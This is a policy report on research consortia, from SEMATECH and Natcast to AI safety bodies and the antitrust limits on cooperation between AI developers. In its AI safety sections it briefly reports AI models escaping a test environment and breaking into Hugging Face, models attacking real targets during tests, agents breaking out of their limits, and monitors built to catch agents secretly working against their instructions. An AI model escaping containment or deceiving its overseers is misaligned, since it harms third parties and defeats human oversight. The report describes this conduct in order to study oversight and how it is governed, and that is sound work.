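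SEMATECH later took public money again, this time from New York State, which drew the consortium's research and then its headquarters from Austin to Albany, much as Texas had won the original plant in 1988. Part of New York's state university system absorbed SEMATECH in 2015.

Federal audits had ended with the federal grant, so the reasons for SEMATECH's decline are harder to establish than those for the 1992 departures. One likely reason is that SEMATECH had done much of its job. CSIS notes that chip makers and their suppliers now have decades of experience working closely on research, which they lacked in 1987. They had less need of a consortium to bring them together.

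The rising cost of factories probably mattered too. A new plant cost about $100 million in the mid-1980s and at least $1 billion by 1998. Many companies stopped building advanced plants and paid specialists such as TSMC to make their chips. A company without a factory has little reason to pay for research on factory machines, so fewer firms remained to share the cost.

Belgium's imec, a non-profit chip research centre, fared better. It began in 1984 entirely on government money, but by 2024 industry provided 75 per cent of its budget, according to Zhang (2025), in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*. A former American official told Zhang that nearly every major chip company took part. Imec's ownership rules may help explain this. It generally owns the results of its joint programmes, or co-owns them with the partner that helped produce them, and licenses them to the other companies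 in the programme. A company that wants results for itself can pay for a separate project. Partners can therefore share the cost of early research and still keep other work at imec to themselves.

### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52 billion for the American chip industry, including about $11 billion for research. It required the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC) and run it as a consortium with private companies. The center would do research, build prototypes, train workers and set up a fund to invest in start-ups.

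Many people saw the center as a successor to SEMATECH, and CSIS drew lessons for it from SEMATECH, advising the government to let industry lead, leave room for the research programme to change, and press companies to lend their best engineers. SEMATECH had also shown the danger of relying on domestic suppliers alone. It had put $75 million into GCA, a maker of lithography machines, but GCA closed anyway. The 2022 act therefore allowed American companies to work with partners from friendly countries.

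In April 2023 the Commerce Department said it expected a new, independent non-profit to run the center. A committee appointed by the department chose the trustees, who incorporated the organisation that October and later named it Natcast. This reversed the order of events in 1987, when the chip makers incorporated SEMATECH themselves and Congress authorised the government to join them four months later.

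Natcast's plans addressed several complaints about SEMATECH. Small companies had been unable to afford SEMATECH's minimum dues, so Natcast planned to offer start-ups cheaper access to design software and prototype factories, and to invest about $500 million in young companies. Its three main sites were to be a lithography centre in Albany, a design centre in California and a plant in Arizona for packaging finished chips. The Albany site was to receive up to $825 million.

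Member companies would help shape the research programme. Goetzel, who helped plan the investment fund, writes that hundreds of private members signed up and committed millions of dollars. But the government required some companies, including TSMC and Micron, to join as a condition of their federal factory subsidies. Micron had left SEMATECH in 1992. Compulsory membership can secure a company's dues, but it is poor evidence that the company values the research.

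Planners could also depart from SEMATECH on ownership of the results, since SEMATECH had given its members a head start over other buyers. The Institute for Progress's *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024) recommended that as many members as possible receive royalty-free licences during the first ten years, and that Natcast limit the licences to fewer members only after it had settled its research programme. The institute also wanted Natcast to follow imec in using public money to build facilities and then relying more on members' fees.

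On 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump's inauguration, the Commerce Department and Natcast signed a ten-year agreement worth up to $7.4 billion. The department had to pay in advance every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones, and could end the agreement only for particular reasons. SEMATECH's members had accepted similar limits when they promised four years of dues and two years' notice, but in this agreement the partner whose commitment was in doubt was the government.

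### How the government withdrew

The agreement lasted seven months. Former trustees and officials told Zhang that major delays began as soon as the new administration took office. The department's leaders did not give the approvals Natcast needed for its research programme, new awards, investment fund and three sites. By late August Natcast had drawn only $50 million of the $7.4 billion. If these accounts are right, the government was withholding its contribution while still formally a partner.

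On 25 August the Commerce Secretary told Natcast's chief executive that the agreement was void and that the department would not honour it. Lutnick (2025), in *Natcast CEO Letter*, made three main complaints:

- the previous administration had created Natcast illegally;
- it had filled the organisation with its own former officials and advisers;
- it had tried to tie the hands of later administrations by limiting their power to stop the payments.

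In a public statement, the Commerce Department also quoted him calling Natcast a "slush fund" for "Biden loyalists". The legal complaint was more substantial. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 lets a federal agency create a corporation to act on its behalf only if Congress has specifically authorised it. Congress had ordered the department to establish a research center but not mentioned a corporation to run it.

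*Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that the Commerce Department created Natcast, even though private individuals signed its founding papers. The department picked the committee that chose the trustees, and gave the trustees a 249-page guide with ready-made bylaws, most of which they adopted. One trustee had been a senior adviser to the previous Commerce Secretary and had helped plan the center.

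The same office had earlier advised the department informally that the arrangement was lawful, but warned that the question was close and the legal risk significant. In 2025 it decided that this advice had relied too heavily on side remarks in an older opinion. Both views came from the government's own lawyers, not from a court. Even if the later view is correct, the government did not have to abandon a consortium. The administration could have asked Congress to authorise Natcast, or kept the projects going while it found another operator.

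People involved with Natcast disputed the claim that the department could not control it. One former trustee told Zhang that the department could veto every Natcast programme, and thought this was too much power. The Office of Legal Counsel understood that the department had to approve certain projects but that Natcast had great freedom in how it spent the money. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both the department had some control over the work.

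Politico (2025), which interviewed more than 50 people about Natcast's closure, reported that Trump and members of both parties still considered the programme essential to competition with China.

### What replaced Natcast

Natcast laid off most of its staff, and the government cancelled funding for the three sites. The cancellation also hurt the states that had agreed to share the cost. New York had committed $1 billion to expand the Albany complex, and California had promised more than $25 million for the design centre.

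The Commerce Department kept the research money and invited companies and universities to apply for it directly. Each proposal must ask for at least $10 million, and the department may require a share of the revenue in return. Officials called this a "venture capital-style approach". Two former officials expected the department to take shares in private companies in exchange for funding faster product development, instead of paying for riskier early research.

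The department planned to accept proposals until 30 September 2029, so the programme would still have almost three years to run in late 2026. Because separate awards do not require rivals to agree on a research programme or share what they learn, the center has become much closer to a government grant programme than to a research consortium. *Trump Killed an Effort to Secure Our Technological Future*, an article critical of the closure, argues that scattered grants may help some researchers but will not build the lasting institution that Congress wanted.

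Other consortia under the 2022 act survived. In October 2026 Penn State University unveiled new chip research equipment with the Midwest Microelectronics Consortium, which belongs to a separate federal network (Oberdick 2026, *Penn State unveils new semiconductor research capabilities*). The university received $4.3 million in funding and other support through its membership in the consortium.

### When the government is the partner that leaves

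The economists' models of research consortia focus on companies that withhold money or knowledge. Natcast's members faced a different risk because the partner that left was providing nearly all the money.

| | SEMATECH | Natcast |
|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | Chip makers | Trustees chosen by a government-appointed committee |
| Government's share of funding | About half | Almost all |
| Warning before the money ended | About two years | Two weeks |
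| What happened next | Most members stayed and paid more | The organisation closed |

SEMATECH used its two years' warning to cut its budget and recruit foreign companies. Its members had seven years of results to help them judge whether the research was worth its full price. Natcast's members had almost no results to judge, since the government withdrew before most of the research had begun.

Goetzel concludes that planners should start research early, keep the government out of staffing decisions, and build something that private investors would support if public money stopped. He admits that the last is hard, because companies may not invest until the government has paid for the expensive facilities. Planners who follow this advice too closely also risk subsidizing research that companies would gladly fund alone, which needs a subsidy least.

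Larger contributions from members would have given Natcast more time to adapt, and explicit authority from Congress would have removed the main legal argument against it, but neither would have forced a hostile administration to approve new projects. One former Commerce official told Zhang that companies had spent years helping to plan the center "only to have it go away", and expected many of them to stay out of whatever the government proposed next.

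## AI safety consortia, 2023–2026

AI developers formed their first joint safety body in July 2023, while the Commerce Department was still planning the chip centre that Natcast would run. They set it up themselves, as the chip makers had done in 1987, but gave it far less money. Several more bodies have followed in the United States, some led by companies and others by the government, and most do something other than research.

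### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. In their joint announcement, they promised technical evaluations, benchmarks and a public library of solutions (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

The Forum uses a broad definition of a frontier model for its membership. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines it as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. If the best of those older models scores 70 on a set of tests, a general-purpose model that scores 75 would qualify, even if several newer models score 90. The Forum says it chose this definition to include more companies that could contribute to its work.

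The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category that covers trade associations. It says it does not lobby, but it answers government requests for comment and gave evidence to a House subcommittee in June 2026.

Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6*, a copy of the Forum's 2024 tax filing, lists revenue of about $2.0 million and spending of just over $1.0 million. That revenue was about a hundredth of SEMATECH's annual budget, even before adjusting for inflation. It could pay for a small staff and some meetings, but not for a laboratory. The figures exclude the time that member companies' experts spend helping to write the Forum's documents. It is unclear what notice, if any, a member must give before leaving.

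The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists five workstreams: biology, cybersecurity, the companies' safety frameworks, scientific research and information-sharing. By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, according to its *Publications* page. Their subjects include how to measure the computing power used in training and whether developers can monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. At least some of these mainly describe what companies already do, which may help a newer developer catch up but is closer to guidance than to research.

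In March 2025 the Forum also announced an information-sharing agreement, and in February 2026 it reported on the threats and vulnerabilities that companies had shared under the agreement. Sharing this information is harder for members than producing a guidance document, because a company may have to admit that someone got past its safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum's most technical joint product, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, came out late in 2026. It presents a common method for rating the severity of bypasses of a model's safeguards against cyberattacks. Without a common method, companies can rate the same weakness differently and spend their time on less dangerous weaknesses. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,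 Microsoft and OpenAI gave statements of support. Meta did not, although this is weak evidence about how far it still takes part in the Forum.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founders also fund outside research. In October 2023, they and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million in total. The donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

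The Fund has made two rounds of grants. In the first, in 2024, it invited researchers to develop ways of evaluating models' capabilities and risks. It limited the grants to research on models that developers had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This kept the companies' unreleased work private, but it also meant that the grantees could not help decide whether a new model was safe enough to release.

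The Fund invited proposals for its second round in late 2024 and received more than 100. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients in December 2025. They share more than $5 million, an average of roughly $450,000 each. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, is building monitors that look for signs that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) is secretly working against its instructions. The University of Illinois is studying the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate computers.

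AI models change so much in a year that an applicant who designed a test around the best models of late 2024 would have had to revise it for the models available when the award was announced.

Some of the Fund's grants have produced tools that every developer can use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes tests of whether models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses or bacteria. One of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. As with the chip makers' Semiconductor Research Corporation, the developers did not have to share anything with one another to get these tools.

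The Fund has become less independent of the companies. An outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first, but in June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum, which is the companies' own association, now manages grants to people who test those companies' models. The Health Effects Institute avoided this arrangement by keeping its sponsors out of scientific decisions. The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security research.

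### The consortium that NIST convened

In November 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, invited organisations to join a consortium on AI safety. More than 600 sent letters of interest within the 75 days allowed, according to NIST. When the Commerce Secretary announced the consortium on 8 February 2024, it had more than 200 members.

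Amazon joined the consortium, as did the Frontier Model Forum and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. The current and provisional members that gave statements to NIST also included the oil company BP, the Cleveland Clinic, California's technology department and a company that provides mental health care for children. Such a wide membership is useful for writing guidance that many kinds of organisation will have to follow, but it makes the consortium a poor place for a frontier developer to discuss an unreleased model.

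Each member had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard federal contract for joint work between a government laboratory and outside partners. Organisations that could not legally sign one could join under a separate agreement. A CRADA lets the laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money, so members could not expect matching funds like those SEMATECH received.

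Members offer their own people and tools instead. Civic Hacker, a software company, said it was contributing staff, software, prototypes and memos. NIST expected members to work with its staff and with one another, but did not promise to use everything they offered. It also said the work would be open and transparent, so paying members would not get a head start like the one SEMATECH offered.

The consortium has changed its name twice. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium, named after the new NIST institute it was meant to support. It later became the NIST AI Consortium. The institute also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. By October the consortium was the NIST SI Consortium,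 the name ExecutiveGov uses.

Its members work in task groups. Task Group 8 deals with what AI agents can do and how to monitor and contain them. In October 2026 its members gave feedback on federal guidance for developers whose agents break out of their limits during training or testing. NIST issued the guidance with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

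The guidance has ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. The practices include watching for unexpected activity and confirming that an agent has been contained before letting it resume work. The agencies adapted much of the guidance from existing advice on cyberattacks.

This is the clearest recent example of what the consortium produces. The task group's members probably know more than most officials about how agents misbehave, so their comments may have improved the guidance a good deal. But the agencies wrote it, and commenting on a draft does not require companies to fund or do research together.

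NIST may also be building something closer to a shared facility. In July 2026 it launched a testbed that evaluates models on hidden data, so that developers cannot train them on the answers. NIST runs the testbed itself, and the consortium does not appear to have its own laboratory.

### The government's testing centre

The institute that the consortium was founded to support is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It tests frontier models and their safeguards, and it led the work on the October guidance. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

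CAISI has no permanent head. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been acting director of the center.

In August members of Congress began to ask why the center no longer released its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the center had stopped publishing its research. The center did issue guidance in October, but that guidance covers what developers should do and does not give the public information about how their models behaved, as the earlier reports did.

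Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that officials could alter or soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the center more money. OpenAI, whose models the center might test, has asked that the center receive more support.

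Better testing methods would help every developer. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the final result, so an agent that books the right flight passes even if it did something harmful along the way. To catch the harm, a tester has to examine every step. Developers could work on such methods together without revealing how they train their models, although records of agents doing real work may contain information that the developers or their customers want to keep private.

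### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic, which are rivals, have also cooperated without a joint organisation. In summer 2025 each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They used models already on sale and relaxed some of the usual safeguards to allow the tests. Neither company had to hand over a model or explain how it had trained one.

They published their results that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, up to 70 per cent of the time in some tests. OpenAI's own models answered more often but also made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to cooperate with harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's models.

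Each company designed its own tests, so the public could not use the results to compare the models on a single scale. The differences were still useful, because a rival's tests can reveal problems that a company's own tests miss. The companies called the exercise a pilot, and it is unclear whether they have repeated it.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before developers released them. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. He thought the organisation would need substantial funding, mostly from the industry, to hire good staff and pay for large-scale testing.

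That month Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar, an independent regulator with industry input. Officials drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support within the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed the plan, and that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

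On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They tentatively planned to call the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As 李 describes the plan, the Authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
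- set out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- accredit independent auditors.

The companies had not decided whether the Authority would also test models itself. Some people in the working group thought the government's center had too few resources to do the testing, but it was unclear how the center and the Authority would divide the work. Membership was also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to face the first evaluations, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

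Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore be writing rules that could later bind competitors who had no part in drafting them. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Another criticism came from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation, which may not solve the problem.

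The Authority does not appear to have started work. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. This is the clearest statement from any of the three companies, but it describes only a plan. Later details came from unnamed people. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, repeated the companies' hope of a launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but said that The Next Web had not verified the report. By early December, none of the three companies seems to have announced that the Authority exists.

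### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Six days later about two dozen companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance. It had more than 120 members by 4 August, including Nvidia, Intel and Visa, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

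Members contribute software they have already written. Microsoft gave a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, along with three other projects, and Amazon gave a language for specifying who may do what in a computer system. Other companies can use these contributions at once, but each member chooses what to give away and will naturally prefer code that does not help its rivals much.

The Alliance has also proposed a confidential channel for reporting security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. Its staff or members would analyse the reports, warn anyone affected and look for failures that recur across companies. Nvidia, Hugging Face and three security and software companies led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation published the proposal for comment.

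OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined by early August. Their absence would make the channel's pool of incident reports less useful, because these companies had the most capable agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed some of the most serious incidents of the year. Anthropic reported on 31 July that three of its models had attacked real targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

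Microsoft and Amazon have joined both the Alliance and the Frontier Model Forum, so they could pass some lessons between the two groups, though they would have to keep any confidentiality promises they had made in either.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House brought technology leaders together to sign an Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. They agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company should have:

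- controls during training and deployment, to track whether models behave as intended and keep them from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems;
- outside auditors who check them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

CNA reported that officials met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. They also "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then to review compliance, a weaker commitment than the others.

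President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. A company that withdrew would face embarrassment but no penalty under its terms. It might still get into legal trouble if it falsely told customers that it was following the Accord. The Federal Trade Commission has already opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible deceptive practices.

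Each company's duties under the Accord concern its own operations. An auditor might find a problem at one developer that also exists at another, but the published commitments do not appear to require the companies to share such findings.

### Research, standards and commitments

None of these bodies is a research consortium like SEMATECH, which had pooled dues, a shared research programme and engineers on loan from its members. The AI Safety Fund is the most similar in its funding, because rivals jointly pay for research that all of them can use, but outsiders do that research.

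| Body | Who takes part | Money or other support | Government's role | What it mainly does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier developers | $2.0 million in revenue in 2024 | None in running it | Guidance and information-sharing |
| AI Safety Fund | Developers and donors pay, outside researchers do the work | Just over $10 million in total | None | Research grants |
| NIST consortium | More than 200 organisations in 2024 | Members' staff and tools | Runs it | Advice on federal guidance and standards |
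| Standards Authority | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as planners | Not announced | None planned | Would set standards for testing, reporting and auditing |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | More than 120 organisations | Donated software | None apparent | Shared code and a plan for incident reports |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Each company pays for its own controls | Convened the companies and set dates with them | Voluntary commitments |

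The mutual testing of 2025 came closer to joint research in practice, since researchers at two rival companies examined each other's products and published their findings. But the companies had no common budget or agreement to continue, so either could stop at any time.

The Authority could move closer to SEMATECH's model if its founders decide it should run its own tests. It would then need computing power, specialist staff and access to unreleased models, and the companies would have to agree on how to pay for them. If it only writes standards and accredits auditors, it will need much less from its members, but others will have to do the research behind those standards.

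## Antitrust law and cooperation between AI developers, 2024–2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the US government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between competing AI developers. Within days OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said he saw no need for a waiver if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only wanted to talk about safety, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express.

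Safety cooperation covers several activities that antitrust law treats differently. Rival developers might do research together, exchange information about incidents and threats, set common standards for releasing models, or agree to slow development. Joint research carries little legal risk if the companies plan it carefully, but an agreement to slow development might be illegal whatever its purpose.

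### The withdrawn guidelines

In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, issued guidelines for companies that wanted to work with competitors. The guidelines set out "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would not normally challenge. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman under President Trump, said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

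In February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into what should replace the guidelines. They stopped taking comments in May, had issued nothing by July, and seem to have issued no new guidelines since.

New guidelines might not help the leading AI developers much. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, proposed a safety zone for joint research among companies that together hold up to 25 per cent of a market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly exceed that combined share. Guidelines also describe only what federal agencies intend to do, so they cannot stop a competitor or a state from suing.

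### Joint research

A joint project to build tests for dangerous capabilities, or to work out how to inspect a model's internal calculations, would fit the 1984 Act's definition of a joint research venture well. A court would therefore judge it under the rule of reason, by its effects on competition.

Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. Each would give the other access and promise not to keep the other's data. If they sign it, they could register the project. An antitrust plaintiff who proved a $100 million loss from the project could then recover that amount plus interest and costs, instead of $300 million.

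The Act's limit on exchanging cost information could matter for AI because the computing power used to train a model affects both its capabilities and its cost. Developers studying how dangerous capabilities grow with computing power might have good reason to share how much they use, but they would need to show that the study required this information.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that notification will generally not help, because urgent safety work rarely begins with a formal contract. An engineer who finds a flaw that probably affects a rival's model needs to call the rival that day. The agencies can also review a plan in advance, but this often takes months. These problems affect informal contacts, but a standing consortium could avoid some of them by registering one agreement broad enough to cover its engineers' later work.

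### Incidents and threats

Developers have a reason to share information about distillation, in which one company trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed signs of large distillation campaigns by Chinese companies. A campaign may use accounts at several developers, each of which sees only part of it. Developers could compare suspicious accounts, network addresses and coded versions of the questions without discussing prices or plans.

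This kind of exchange is probably lawful already. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and in 2015 Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law. But the exemption was designed for conventional cyberattacks and may not cover information about other risks from AI. It was due to expire at the end of September 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and it is unclear whether Congress has renewed it.

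Companies have remained cautious. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified that its members had taken a conservative approach even to discussing how to detect distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". Countering it is legally harder because companies that agree to cut off the same customer may appear to be organising a boycott.

It is hard to tell how much of this caution comes from the law. A Just Security article calls antitrust fears a central factor but acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating. Its writers advised on a bill to create an antitrust exemption, so they had reason to stress the legal obstacle. Several antitrust experts told reporters that existing law already allows companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks.

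### Common standards for release

When two developers write and publish a test of whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, they are doing joint research. If each then decides separately not to release a model that fails, they have made no agreement about what to sell. But if they promise each other not to release such a model, they have restricted marketing, and the 1984 Act does not protect that promise.

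The standards themselves can also harm competitors. AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a rival's model passes it. A court would ask whether the standard was reasonably tied to its purpose and whether the companies had shaped it to suit themselves. A company could fail on the second point even if its concern about safety was sincere. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face both questions.

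Even an agreement to give the government more time to test models could carry antitrust risk. A recent executive order asked developers to allow a voluntary 30-day review before release. A company that offered 90 days on its own might lose two months of sales to its rivals. If all companies agreed to wait 90 days, none would fall behind, but a court could see the agreement as a limit on output.

### An agreement to slow development

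Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without hearing any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause in AI development could count as such an agreement, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

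The 1984 Act would not protect such a pause, because holding back a model is not research and the Act excludes agreements to restrict production or marketing. The Act allows limits on members' other research, but only to protect proprietary information, which is not the purpose of a slowdown. Developers could register a joint study of how dangerous a model is, but the registration would not cover an agreement to delay the model because of the findings.

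The companies' antitrust risk depends on what they promise. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, which stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger.

If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. A formal promise among developers to pause carries the most legal risk. They could instead each sign a contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still halt its competitors' work.

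A pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit to it in writing, check one another's compliance and penalise anyone who cheats, but each of these steps is evidence of an agreement.

A court that did consider the reasons for a pause might still reject them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not defend a restriction on competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Felstead accepts that judges might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not customers. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out whether they would be.

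The 1969 pollution case against the carmakers ended without a ruling that could guide AI developers. The government accused the carmakers of agreeing to delay devices that made cars cleaner, whereas AI developers would be agreeing to delay the products that create the danger. This seems a good reason for Congress to treat the two kinds of agreement differently, but it does not by itself change how a court would apply the Sherman Act.

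### The waiver and the Banks–Schiff bill

Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, developers in democratic countries would coordinate standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that coordination between companies was legally difficult, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

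He called the waiver narrow, but it could have large effects if companies used it to jointly limit their pace. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described AI companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would permit cooperation between AI developers. Senator Banks's office presented it as a defence against Chinese espionage in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). The bill's text is much broader, covering risks such as the theft of models, help with making weapons, loss of human control and AI that dangerously improves itself.

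The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information or "assistance" to deal with these risks. Assistance includes staff, data and hardware, so developers could lend one another engineers, much as SEMATECH's members lent engineers to the consortium. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI, provided they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the planned restriction.

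| Kind of cooperation | Current law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research | Courts weigh benefits and harms, and registration limits damages | Exempt if it is exclusively about the listed risks |
| Information on incidents and threats | Probably lawful, but without clear protection for AI | Exempt on the same condition |
| Common standards for release | Shared tests are low risk, joint promises not to release are much riskier | Shared tests exempt, joint limits exempt after notice |
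| Agreement to slow down | Possibly illegal without regard to its purpose | Exempt after notice, if reducing the listed risks is the exclusive purpose |

To rely on either exemption in court, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively for safety, with no more than an insubstantial part of its action serving another purpose. A developer that delayed a model partly because the model was not ready to sell could lose the protection. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a delay that would probably increase the risks overall, perhaps by letting a less careful developer catch up.

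The bill's safeguards have gaps. Its exemption for sharing information expressly excludes price-fixing and boycotts, but its exemption for delays does not. A delay agreement that openly fixed prices would presumably fail the exclusive-purpose test. Even an agreement made in good faith could keep prices up, because customers would have to keep buying older models.

The Justice Department would also have to keep the companies' notices secret, so a small developer might never learn that its largest competitors had agreed to a delay. Under the 1984 Act, the government publishes a notice of each registered venture, which at least lets outsiders know that it exists.

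Representative Bob Latta had already proposed a similar provision on delays in June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, so the bill's provision was not a response to Amodei's essay. Latta also introduced the House version of the bill, which went to the Judiciary Committee. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it.

### The charge of a cartel

Cohere's Aidan Gomez argued in reply to Amodei that companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules for AI "behind an antitrust waiver". Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, summarises Gomez as arguing that the calls for safety look like a disguised anti-competitive scheme, in which the largest developers would define standards that smaller ones had to meet. Mills also reports a concern that a slower pace would hurt challengers most, because they must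 improve quickly to compete with companies that have already secured large supplies of chips.

Ferguson made a related objection, giving his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Regulation can keep new competitors out, and an exemption lets the existing companies stop competing with one another. A month earlier, he had called competition between developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their nearly weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). An agreement to slow down would reduce the competition he praised.

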